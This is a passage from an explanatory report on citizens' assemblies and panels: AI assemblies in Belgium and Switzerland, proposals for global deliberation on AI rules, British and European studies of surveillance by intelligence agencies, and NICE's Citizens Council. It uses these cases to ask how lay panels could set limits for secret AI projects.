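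### Assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a panel on AI while the country held the presidency of the EU Council in 2024. The organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 members by lot, according to the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. Each member received €320, and childcare if needed. They met over three weekends between February and April, and only three dropped out.

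The panel wrote nine "key messages". One was that AI should help people at work without replacing them, and another was that the EU should treat deepfakes as high risk. Members were surprised to learn that the EU's new AI Act put deepfakes in a low-risk category. They also wanted people involved throughout any decision made with AI, especially in high-risk cases such as medical diagnosis and loans. They admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view on the economy, and suggested a separate panel on it.

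The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre wrote to 7,000 people. Of the 734 who completed a survey, 177 volunteered, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them.

The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. University-educated people made up 44 per cent of those surveyed, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group. People on the political right were less likely to volunteer, and the lottery only partly corrected this.

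Over four days in November 2025, the members agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical criteria. In their preamble, the members also called for limits on autonomous decision-making by AI systems. In the earlier survey, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals dealt specifically with that danger.

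Members of both bodies became more favourable to AI. On a five-point scale, the Belgians' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. When the Swiss organisers asked members at the end how their views had changed, members on average reported a more favourable opinion. These shifts are in the same direction as those in the polls, but they are weaker evidence because neither body had a control group.

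This pattern has at least two possible explanations. People may fear AI less when they know more about it, or the organisers may have presented it attractively. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 applications. The main expert in the Swiss assembly's early sessions was a professor from the EPFL centre, which organised the event and helped fund it. One of the proposals asked for lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL as an example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but it is hard to tell from their ratings whether a briefing was slanted, because the organisers had arranged most of what they heard.

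### What the authorities did

The organisers of the Belgian panel planned a ceremony on 25 May 2024 at which the federal government, European institutions, companies and civil society groups would give feedback. The published plan did not oblige anyone to adopt any of the panel's messages or explain why not. Negotiations on the AI Act had finished before the panel did, so its complaint about deepfakes came too late to change the text. Members asked firmly for follow-up and described their work as only the first step.

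The authorities had even less obligation to act on the Swiss assembly's proposals, because a university had convened it. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on the first day. Its organisers described the proposals as a basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, and said they would look for ways to bring them into future debates.

Local government may offer better prospects. In 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked a civic assembly how the county should use AI. According to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, by the think tank New America, the assembly had 40 members and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations over three weekends. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, instead reported that 29 residents met and wrote the proposals. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July, as Richmond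 (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. This does not mean the council has adopted the recommendations, but it can carry out those about the county's own services without waiting for another government.

Ireland has the strongest record of acting on citizens' assemblies, including the one that preceded its abortion referendum, but it has not yet held one on AI. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended one in December 2025, among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025). The committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. In a press release from his party, Fine Gael, the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, then urged the government to set up the assembly (*Government should establish Citizens' Assembly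 on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Plans for a global deliberation

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helps to design citizens' assemblies, thinks that national exercises are too slow and too small. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a worldwide deliberation that would write a constitution for AI. It would have three tiers:

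1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Language models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months, with separate results by region so that disagreements stayed visible.
2. Participants from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and would correct or replace parts of it.
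3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, perhaps convened by the United Nations, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The order reflects her worry that there may be little time. If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, there would at least be a draft, and if it advances more slowly, the later tiers would improve on it. She argues that the first tier is feasible, citing Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. For the second, she cites a 2022 Meta forum on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries.

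Landemore accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. The comparison shows that people can repair a document with an unfair origin, but it gives less reason to expect them to do so quickly. A delay would matter if the first draft guided AI during the years when the most important decisions are made.

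Language models might also distort what people told them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A single model's draft would be hard to check, so she suggests having several models debate it, which might leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. She concedes that a few companies would still control all the models, so she wants people to take over in the second and third tiers.

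Landemore does not expect the AI constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States and companies that defied the constitution would damage their reputations, and others might exclude them from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips and computing power. She admits that many signatories violate the Declaration daily, but argues that a weak norm still gives people something to organise around, and that the alternative is to leave the decisions to a handful of companies and a couple of governments.

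Anthropic's first constitution for Claude gives this view some support, since it drew on the Declaration although no law required it. But a breach damages a reputation only if other people find out about it. If a secret project broke the global constitution, campaigners could not cite the breach and other governments could not punish it until someone leaked it. A state that already led the world in chips would also have little to fear from losing access to other countries' supplies. Reputation is therefore likely to be least effective as a constraint on the kind of project that most needs outside rules.

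Landemore came closer to this problem a month later. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that rival laboratories and states might all prefer to slow down if each could trust the others to do so. That trust would require verification and a witness every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

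Citizens could set limits in public, and inspectors with access could check whether developers kept to them. This arrangement would depend on governments admitting inspectors to their own projects, but the promises in September came from companies.

Other campaigners are working through existing institutions. Citizens' Track on AI wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

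### Who set the agenda

Participants in the deliberative polls rated proposals that someone else had written. They could question experts about these proposals but could not add their own. In the 2023 forum, Meta also chose the countries. The advantage of fixed wording is that everyone knows exactly what participants supported if, say, 80 per cent want workplaces to decide how people use AI glasses there.

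The two European bodies had much more freedom. The Belgian organisers set three broad questions and let members choose the themes, and the Swiss members picked five issues from eight that had emerged in discussion. Their conclusions were correspondingly loose. The Belgian organisers asked for a vision instead of recommendations because they feared that technical advice would soon be obsolete, and they left out any description of how AI works. A message such as "AI must help people without replacing them" may last for many years, but an employer could claim to follow it while cutting half the staff.

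Members of a panel that set binding rules would need the power to raise subjects that officials preferred to avoid, and then to settle wording precise enough for someone to recognise a breach. An assembly could raise such subjects and vote on exact proposals at the end, but it would probably need more than the four to six days that the Swiss and Belgian members had.

None of the polls or assemblies required anyone to follow their results. Experience with ordinary public consultations, where anyone can send comments, suggests that even a duty to reply might help. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, found a persistent gap between what governments promised to do with people's comments and what they did. It recommends, among other things, that policymakers respond to comments. Members of a lottery-selected panel give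 up whole weekends, so they have even more reason to expect a reply.

### Military and classified AI

Most of these exercises dealt with consumer products, jobs or public services. The Belgian panel also chose defence and security as one of its themes, after seeing a demonstration of AI in defence. Its members concluded that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in war and crisis situations. They could accept a decision by a machine if people took part in the input phase and controlled the data it used, and they thought AI might be desirable for hitting targets more accurately and so reducing collateral damage.

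This is the closest any panel came to setting a rule for a secret military system, but it would be difficult to apply. Suppose a system selects targets from data that officers approved the night before. The officers took part in the input phase and controlled the data, as the panel asked, but nobody decided to attack the particular people the system chose. It is unclear from the panel's text whether that is acceptable, and the military's own lawyers would probably interpret it.

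The approval also depended on whether AI is in fact more accurate, since only then would it reduce collateral damage. Members could not have checked this for a system whose test results were secret. They could have made their approval conditional on a stated error rate without knowing any secrets, but they would have had to trust whoever reported the system's actual rate.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that members of any of these panels saw classified material. A British panel on how intelligence agencies use data came closer to the problem of secrecy, because the activity it had to judge was secret.

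## Citizens' panels on how intelligence agencies use data

Intelligence agencies are hard for outsiders to judge for some of the same reasons a secret AI project would be. They collect data on people without their knowledge, analyse more and more of it with software, and keep much of what they do secret. Researchers have nevertheless asked ordinary people to judge this work using public information, in nine European countries in 2014 and in Britain a decade later.

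### The British panel and survey

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023) proposed a framework for deciding whether an intrusion into someone's privacy is proportionate. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) reported what the public thought.

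The researchers commissioned a citizens' panel of 33 people through Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public deliberations, and also used a much larger survey. According to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the polling company interviewed 3,035 adults online in October and November 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation. It also surveyed 519 people aged 18 to 24. A panel of 33 that mirrored the adult population would have only three or four members of that age, too few to show whether young people think differently.

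The survey questions did not require any secrets. Savanta asked whether an agency should process certain kinds of data, such as public posts, private text messages or medical records, about a "person of interest". Respondents did not need to know who the person was or what the agency could already find out. They were also asked about purposes, and their support depended heavily on these, as figures in Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security* and by Carter, in *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime*, show:

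| Purpose of collecting and processing personal data | Support (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79 |
| Detecting foreign spies | 75 |
| Investigating a crime with which the person may be connected | 69 |
| Shaping an agency's long-term strategies and policies | 52 |
| Creating automated tools to predict behaviour | 42 |
| Sharing the data with commercial organisations | 28 |

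People were much more willing to let an agency use data to catch someone than to let it use the same data for planning or building tools. A secret AI project would need data mainly to build its system, so the 79 per cent who support terrorism investigations might not support the project.

Twenty-eight per cent opposed predictive tools and, according to Biometric Update, 42 per cent supported them, which leaves about 30 per cent who took neither side. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* put support at only one in ten, but Biometric Update gives a fuller set of figures, so its number is probably more accurate.

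Support also varied between groups. Forty-nine per cent of people aged 18 to 34 supported agencies processing public posts on social media, compared with 61 per cent of those over 55. Vulnerable adults were less supportive than others, at 52 per cent compared with 62 per cent. An overall majority can therefore hide doubts among the people a mistake may harm most.

### Human and machine analysis

Powell and colleagues also wanted to know whether people mind less if a machine analyses their data instead of a person. If automated analysis hardly counts as an intrusion, agencies can more easily justify running it on millions of people. In 2005, during the controversy over surveillance by the National Security Agency, the American judge Richard Posner claimed that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in *Would you mind being watched by machines?*, a paper on privacy and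 data mining).

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, notes that software could reduce intrusion because analysts would read less personal data themselves. It also notes that some people think the intrusion is the same whether a person or software reads the data, and that an agency with better software may process material it previously lacked the capacity to examine.

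Powell and colleagues found that the British public, unlike Posner, did not consider automated processing inherently less intrusive than human processing, and that people cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. Oswald told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent will always be intrusive, even if no one sees the data.

People can decide, without learning any secrets, whether they mind a machine reading their messages. But to judge the machine's accuracy they would need to know its real error rate, as the Belgian panel would have needed to for military AI.

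### What more information did to people's views

In the survey, 61 per cent of people said they understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", and 7 per cent said "a lot". Only 15 per cent were fully aware that agencies can gather information about people in Britain without their knowledge, according to Tech Monitor. Powell mentioned earlier research suggesting that James Bond-style fiction influences how the public imagines national security.

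Many people assumed that hardly anyone supervises the agencies, and were surprised and reassured to learn what procedures an agency must follow before it collects data. Those procedures are public law, so organisers can explain them without disclosing anything classified. Carter reported that many people wanted more education about the safeguards, but their interest in the rules doesn't show whether they would accept hearing nothing about the operations.

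The researchers concluded that greater awareness of oversight would probably increase trust significantly. Lomas, who studies intelligence, is more doubtful about the general idea that releasing more information builds trust by helping the public judge institutions better. He calls this idea crude but widespread, and says that evidence on British trust in the agencies is still fragmented.

People in the study became more concerned when they learned what agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data, but were reassured when they learned about the safeguards. This is a reason for caution, because whoever writes a briefing can influence people's trust by choosing how much space to give each topic.

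Panel members were especially concerned about accuracy and fairness, and wanted safeguards. People considered robust oversight a top priority across all the uses of data in the study. This is a sensible request from people who cannot see the secrets themselves, but it leaves open who should do the overseeing and what they should do when they find a breach.

An earlier expert panel had also called for better oversight. After Edward Snowden leaked details of American and British surveillance, Britain's deputy prime minister set up a panel at RUSI to examine whether government surveillance was legal and effective, and how it affected privacy. Brooke, one of its members, writes in *The Independent Surveillance Review Panel* that the work was not easy and that she expected several times to write a minority report with one or two others. In the end the panel agreed that the security services should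 continue to collect communications data in bulk, with better oversight and safeguards.

### Citizen summits in nine countries

The European exercise was part of SurPRISE, an EU-funded research project. *Public Feeling on Privacy, Security, Surveillance* (2015) reports 2,000 participants from Austria, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The organisers usually describe these as nine EU countries, although Norway and Switzerland are not members.

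*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) describes how the team ran the twelve one-day events. Participants in each country considered two of three technologies: "smart" CCTV, which matches camera images to a database; smartphone location tracking; and deep packet inspection, which companies and governments use to read the content of internet communications.

For the two British summits, a market research company recruited 214 people to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation. Recruiters approached some people in a Birmingham shopping mall and found others by phone or in the company's database, without using a lottery. Each participant received a £100 voucher and, before the event, an illustrated booklet.

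The day worked like this:

1. Participants answered questions about security, privacy and their trust in institutions, using keypads.
2. They watched a short film about the first technology and voted on it.
3. They discussed it for 45 minutes at tables of eight or nine, then voted again.
4. They did the same for the second technology.
5. Each table wrote a policy recommendation, and everyone answered some final questions.

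The films took the place of evidence from inside the agencies. The team interviewed people from industry, regulators, security bodies, campaign groups and universities on camera, and cut an hour and 45 minutes of material to seven minutes for each film. The booklet went through four internal reviews, a review by an advisory board and three trials with members of the public. These checks could catch biased wording, but they couldn't show whether secret information was missing.

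British participants judged the two technologies quite differently, although they had similar opinions of the agencies using them (in per cent who agreed):

| Statement | Smart CCTV | Deep packet inspection |
|---|---|---|
| It is an effective security tool | 77 | 57 |
| It improves national security | 80 | 66 |
| Its level of intrusion is justified | 68 | 46 |
| Agencies that use it are trustworthy | 30 | 31 |
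| Agencies that use it do not abuse their power | 16 | 12 |

The researchers tested the common assumption that people trade privacy for security. If people did, their support for a technology should depend directly on how effective and intrusive they thought it was. The researchers found instead that the trustworthiness of the institutions mattered most, and this held across countries.

In Britain, however, only 30 per cent agreed that agencies using smart CCTV were trustworthy, yet 68 per cent considered its intrusiveness justified, so many people must have accepted the cameras without being convinced about the agencies. Trust may help explain why some people are more supportive than others, but it does not explain why most people supported smart CCTV. People also gave all these answers on the same day, so some may have rated the agencies well because they already liked the technology.

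During the day, the share of people concerned about their own privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent. Thirty per cent said they had become more negative about surveillance technologies and 15 per cent more positive, whereas members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies on AI had become more favourable to AI. News is unlikely to have caused a change within a few hours. The films, the booklet and the conversation could each have contributed, but the votes do not fully show how much each did.

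Some participants were blunt about what they had not been told. One table wanted the government to publish statistics on the benefits of deep packet inspection, and asked, "How many interceptions have taken place?" A man asked whom the agencies answered to. Another recommendation was that a publicly elected, independent body monitor the agencies and report its findings to the public.

Britain already had a similar body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), Parliament created the committee in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament, so they need not all be elected, and they oversee the policies, spending, administration and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Describing the committee to a panel reveals no secrets, but disclosing how many messages an agency intercepts might. The panel would have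 to rely on the committee for that kind of information or do without it.

### Invented scenarios in place of secret facts

The summits were able to use films about real technologies because these were publicly known, partly through Snowden's leaks. Outsiders may know nothing comparable about a secret AI project, so organisers would probably have to invent a case. For example, they might tell a panel that a system has read two million people's messages and named 50 suspects in a bomb plot, 45 of whom are innocent. They could then ask whether the police should be allowed to search all 50 homes before a person has checked the list.

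A scenario like this preserves the conflict between values, because members have to weigh a possible attack against 45 wrongful searches. That is harder than agreeing that AI should be both safe and fair. Organisers can also publish the scenario so critics can object to it and other groups can try it.

Scenarios can even produce limits precise enough to check. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a representative survey in Finland about software that screens travellers for criminals and terrorists. To estimate what rate of false positives Finns would consider justifiable, the researchers told respondents how many innocent travellers the software would flag and asked them to weigh security against privacy. A panel could set a similar limit for a secret system, and inspectors could check whether the system stays within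 it.

But a panel cannot learn from a scenario what the real rate is, or whether the system has some other fault that nobody mentioned. A scenario may also seem realistic only because it matches what people already expect. In Ipsos MORI's *PRISMS D9.1 Focus Groups Report*, which covers groups in seven European countries, participants found a story about airport security realistic because it matched what they expected of such checks, and most accepted the situation it described. People's expectations of a new kind of AI may come mostly from films and chatbots, so a true account might seem far-fetched to them.

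Whoever writes the scenario can also steer the answer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61 per cent when the researchers described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and more effective than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they described them as offensive and no more effective. Both purpose and effectiveness varied, so the figures do not show which mattered more. Officials could supply both details to a panel considering a secret project.

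A writer can steer people even with accurate numbers. Suppose that software screens a million travellers, ten of whom are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

innocent people flagged = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

share of flagged people who are dangerous = 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09 per cent

The writer could truthfully say either that the software clears 99 per cent of innocent travellers or that it flags more than 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. A panel that heard only the first statement would probably set a looser rule.

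Organisers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning groups different versions of a scenario. If support is 41 per cent for one version and 61 per cent for another, they know that the answer depends on a detail and can ask the panel to make its rule conditional on it. They can also let opponents of the project write some of the scenarios.

Even with both precautions, the panel wouldn't know whether any version is close to the truth. Someone with access to the secrets, such as a member of the Intelligence and Security Committee, could check the scenarios and warn the panel about misleading ones. But if the checker objected to a scenario because it understated what the system could do, a foreign government might learn something from the objection.

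### No duty to act

No agency had to act on the results of either exercise. The SurPRISE team delivered the summits' recommendations to the European Commission in country reports and a combined report. The Commission does not run the national intelligence agencies that participants had judged, so it could not have carried out most of what they wanted alone. In Britain, 62 per cent of participants thought their summit had produced valuable insights for politicians.

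The CETaS study came from a research institute with no authority over the agencies. Sir Brian Leveson chaired a discussion of the findings. As investigatory powers commissioner, he supervises the agencies' use of covert powers, and his office can inspect secret work that the 33 panel members could not see. He welcomed the research and hoped it would help inform decisions, but the study did not oblige him to check whether the agencies met the panel's demands.

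## How the NICE Citizens Council set values for decisions on confidential evidence

Unlike the citizens who judged the intelligence agencies, a citizens' panel in British healthcare had a way to influence official decisions for more than a decade. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new drugs and other treatments, and the health service in England has to fund the ones that its appraisal committees recommend. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council to advise on the moral questions behind these decisions. The council discussed values in public, and the expert committees then applied those values when they judged each drug, partly on evidence that the manufacturer had supplied in confidence.

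*NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019), a study based on 32 policy documents and eight interviews, quotes NICE's admission that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the health service treats. Researchers can estimate that a drug adds four months of life, but they cannot determine from their data whether four months for a dying patient should count for more than four months for someone else.

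The Council had 30 members, who largely reflected the population of the UK. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, wanted genuinely lay people, so he barred doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups and lobbying organisations, The BMJ reported in 2002. Mike Stone, the chief executive of the Patients Association, called the Council a token gesture. He wanted patients to take part in every step of decisions on drugs, which was never the Council's intended role.

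### From a question to a decision

NICE's later chair described the arrangement in a presentation (Haslam, 2016, *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*). It worked like this:

1. A question of values usually came up while NICE's committees were assessing treatments, and NICE put it to the Council.
2. The Council met for two or three days, with members of the public allowed to observe. Members heard experts with different views, worked through exercises and discussed the question.
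3. A report set out the members' conclusions, and NICE invited the public to comment on it.
4. NICE's board received the report with a summary of the comments, and decided what to do with them.
5. The board issued the principles it accepted in a public document called *Social Value Judgements*, first published in 2005.
6. A committee used these principles, along with the medical and economic evidence, to decide whether to recommend a particular drug. NICE published the decision and the reasons for it.

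The Council only advised NICE, which chose the questions and whose board could reject the answers. Once the board adopted a principle, however, the committees were supposed to follow it. According to Charlton, the 2005 edition allowed committees to depart from its 13 principles for valid reasons, while the 2008 edition stated that all guidance should be in line with the principles. A panel with no power of its own can therefore influence binding rules if a body with authority adopts its advice.

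The rules were still fairly loose. Under one principle, committees had to consider how to distribute health resources fairly as well as cost-effectiveness. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) found that NICE's principles on fairness were less specific than those on cost-effectiveness, and that committees had little guidance on how to balance the two. Anthropic's public constitution had a similar gap.

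### How a value becomes a number

NICE's most precise value judgement is its limit on what a treatment may cost for the health it produces. The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines length and quality of life. A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at half that quality. To compare a new drug with current treatment, analysts divide the extra cost by the extra health:

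cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

If a drug costs £15,000 more than current treatment and gives the average patient 0.6 more QALYs, it costs £25,000 per QALY. From 2004, NICE normally regarded a drug as cost-effective if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Above £20,000, a committee had to refer to specific factors, such as how innovative the drug was, and above £30,000, the case for the drug had to be increasingly strong.

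In theory, a drug that costs more per year of healthy life than the threshold takes more health from other patients than it provides, because the health service has to cut other care to pay for it. People can debate how much to pay for a year of healthy life without seeing any company's data, and a committee can then apply the answer to confidential trial results. In this sense the threshold is a value parameter, like a maximum acceptable risk for a secret AI project.

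The calculation also contains value judgements that are harder to notice. NICE's analysts used to discount future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year, so a year of healthy life 30 years from now counted as about 0.36 of a year today. This made a drug for a rare childhood bone cancer look expensive, because the children it saved would benefit for decades. In 2011, after public criticism, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5 per cent in some such cases, at which the same year counts as about 0.64. Someone who debated only the threshold would have missed a choice that nearly doubled the value of a distant benefit. NICE consulted the Council several months after making the change, and the Council gave it qualified support.

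The Council also did not set the threshold. NICE gave the range in its technical manual, and Charlton found that it had never publicly justified the range on empirical or theoretical grounds. NICE asked the Council only to consider when committees should go above the range.

### The rule of rescue

In January 2006 NICE asked the Council about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. For example, a country may spend a large sum searching for one sailor lost at sea, even if spending the same money on treating high blood pressure would save more lives.

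The NICE Citizens Council's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records that 21 of the 27 members thought NICE should apply the rule in certain exceptional cases, while the other six opposed any exception. Members found the term "rule of rescue" unhelpful because people understood it differently, and replaced it with "exceptional case". The majority accepted that money was limited and listed factors for NICE to consider, including whether the patient had a good chance of living longer, what the alternatives were, and whether an exception would encourage other groups to lobby for poor-value treatments.

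NICE did not adopt the rule. In the 2008 edition of its principles, it argued that it also had to consider present and future patients who are anonymous and may have nobody to speak for them. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported that NICE had overruled the Council. Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical and public health director, replied that NICE didn't need a formal rule because its general guidance already allowed for exceptional cases.

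His reply is somewhat persuasive, since the majority had not asked NICE to save lives at any cost. But they had wanted it to develop criteria for a specific exception, and NICE decided that its existing principles were enough. Because both documents were public, a newspaper could compare them and make NICE defend the difference. NICE has kept its position. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes newer principles in which NICE says it cannot apply the rule.

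### Votes on exceptions to the threshold

In November 2008 NICE asked when its committees should recommend treatments that cost more than the threshold. Two of the 29 members present answered "never". The other 27 voted on 15 possible reasons, according to the NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008). Some of the results were:

| Reason for exceeding the threshold | Votes in favour, out of 27 |
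|---|---|
| The treatment is life-saving | 24 |
| The illness results from negligence by the health service | 23 |
| The patients are children | 22 |
| The illness is extremely severe | 21 |
| The illness is rare | 20 |
| The patients are socially disadvantaged | 13 |
| The treatment extends life | 10 |
| Those with a stake in the decision are highly persuasive | 0 |

Two months later, NICE introduced an exception for treatments that extend the lives of terminally ill people. It did so after public and political protest over its rejection of several drugs for advanced cancer. To qualify, a drug had to be for a small group of patients who normally had less than two years to live, and had to offer them at least three more months. The exception in effect raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY. Several of the people Charlton interviewed suggested that NICE had chosen that figure because it needed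 to approve a particular drug.

Only ten members had supported an exception for life-extending treatment, and none had wanted persuasive campaigners to make a difference. The new rule was still partly consistent with the vote, because 21 members had accepted extremely severe illness as a reason for an exception, and terminal cancer is extremely severe. NICE also ran a five-week public consultation on the rule and changed parts of it. Still, campaigners for a specific group of patients seem to have had more influence than the Council.

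The committees applied the new rule immediately. One committee estimated that sunitinib, a drug for kidney cancer, cost about £50,000 per QALY. To bring this down to £30,000, it would have to value the health gains about 70 per cent more highly than usual. The committee recommended the drug.

The Council's advice on severe illness in general had less visible effect. In January 2008, the NICE Citizens Council voted 24 to 2 that committees should take severity into account. All 24 wanted committees to use their judgement instead of changing the QALY formula, because a more complicated formula would make decisions harder for the public to understand. Three years later, Shah and colleagues found no clear case of a committee explicitly giving extra weight to health gains in a severe but non-terminal illness.

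Other advice was closer to what NICE published. In June 2006, 15 members preferred health strategies that particularly benefit the most disadvantaged, 10 preferred the other option and one was undecided (Watts, *Report on NICE Citizens Council meeting inequalities in health*). In 2008 NICE published a principle that it should actively consider reducing health inequalities. The vote may have contributed, but NICE also drew on government policy, research and its own committees' experience.

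### How the Council ended

Researchers followed the Council's first meetings closely. NICE asked them for feedback between the second and third meetings, and NICE and the facilitators changed the format. *Citizens at the Centre* (2006), the book based on their research, reports some encouraging results from the second and third meetings. Members deliberated more as the format changed, though important problems remained.

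Later evidence suggests that NICE gradually stopped relying on the Council's work. It did not update the social value principles after 2008, and several of Charlton's interviewees thought committees no longer consulted the principles regularly. More specific rules, like the one for terminal illness, had taken over much of the principles' role. This made decisions more consistent but left committees less room to consider the circumstances of a case.

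The Council used to meet once or twice a year, but has not met since 2015. Charlton reports no official reason for this. NICE's chair still described the Council in the present tense in March 2016, so it seems to have lapsed without a public decision to abolish it. This can easily happen to an advisory body that nobody is obliged to convene.

In 2020 NICE replaced the social value document with a shorter set of principles. NICE said that these built on the old ones and did not depart from its methods. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, found that the two documents differed considerably, and noted that the old one had contained useful information on subjects such as rare conditions and the rule of rescue.

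The NICE Listens programme took over a similar function in 2021. It holds separate public dialogues on difficult topics, and NICE can adapt each one to the subject and the time available. The first was about health inequalities and the second about environmental sustainability. In a contract notice, NICE valued one dialogue at £131,180, which gives a rough idea of what this kind of deliberation costs. The flexible format probably suits NICE, but a standing council has more chances to notice when its earlier advice has been ignored.

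### Ministers take over the threshold

In December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026. NICE (2025) expected this to allow three to five more recommendations a year, on top of about 70. The industry's trade body has since estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The patients who lose out if the money comes from other services are much harder to identify. NICE had these anonymous people in mind when it declined to adopt the rule of rescue.

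Ministers also gave themselves the power to set the threshold in future, and removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from their instructions. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 203 respondents to a consultation opposed dropping the duty. Many also feared political interference. The government answered that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that an elected government should decide this. It left NICE in charge of its other methods.

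A minister could use the same argument against letting a citizens' panel set binding limits on anything important, since voters cannot remove people chosen by lot. The argument is weaker where voters cannot see what the government has chosen. But in this case the threshold is public, and voters who think it too high or too low know who is responsible.

### Confidential evidence and appeals

Companies applying to NICE decide which data to mark as confidential, but they have to justify their decisions. *Published and unpublished evidence in coverage decision-making for pharmaceuticals in Europe* reports that NICE accepted commercially confidential data only in exceptional cases, and expected companies to publish all information about study methods. The public documents still have many gaps. *Trends in NICE technology appraisals of non-small cell lung cancer drugs* required a search of older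 documents for figures that NICE had blacked out in the latest ones, and most analyses of a drug's effect on the budget were not public.

Commercial confidentiality is nevertheless much weaker than classification. *Evidence quality and uncertainties considered in appraisal documents of drugs*, a plan for a study of drugs for rare diseases, proposes to search German documents or the original publication for data that NICE redacted. Germany's drug assessment institute refuses commercially confidential data and asks companies to waive confidentiality. A health service can insist on this because companies want to sell to it, but a citizens' panel would have no such leverage over a government keeping its own secrets.

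Outsiders could also challenge NICE's decisions. In 2008 a committee recommended pemetrexed, a drug for a cancer that asbestos usually causes. Independent assessors had estimated its cost at £34,500 per QALY, but the committee believed they had probably underestimated the benefits and overestimated the costs. It also noted that patients developed the disease through their work. A local NHS body in Birmingham appealed, arguing that the committee had broken NICE's social value principles by considering the cause of the illness. The appeal panel accepted the committee's assurance that the cause had not affected the decision, and rejected this part of the appeal.

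The Birmingham body could make its case because NICE had published both the principles and the committee's reasoning. Even so, the appeal depended on whether the panel believed the committee's account of its thinking. A secret project would probably not publish its reasoning.

NICE's committees were also independent of the companies whose evidence they judged. The companies still had considerable influence, because from 2006 most appraisals relied on evidence that the manufacturer compiled and independent academics then reviewed. If the staff of a secret project both supplied the facts and applied the citizens' principles to them, the process would lack even that outside review.

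## Trial jurors who are shown classified evidence

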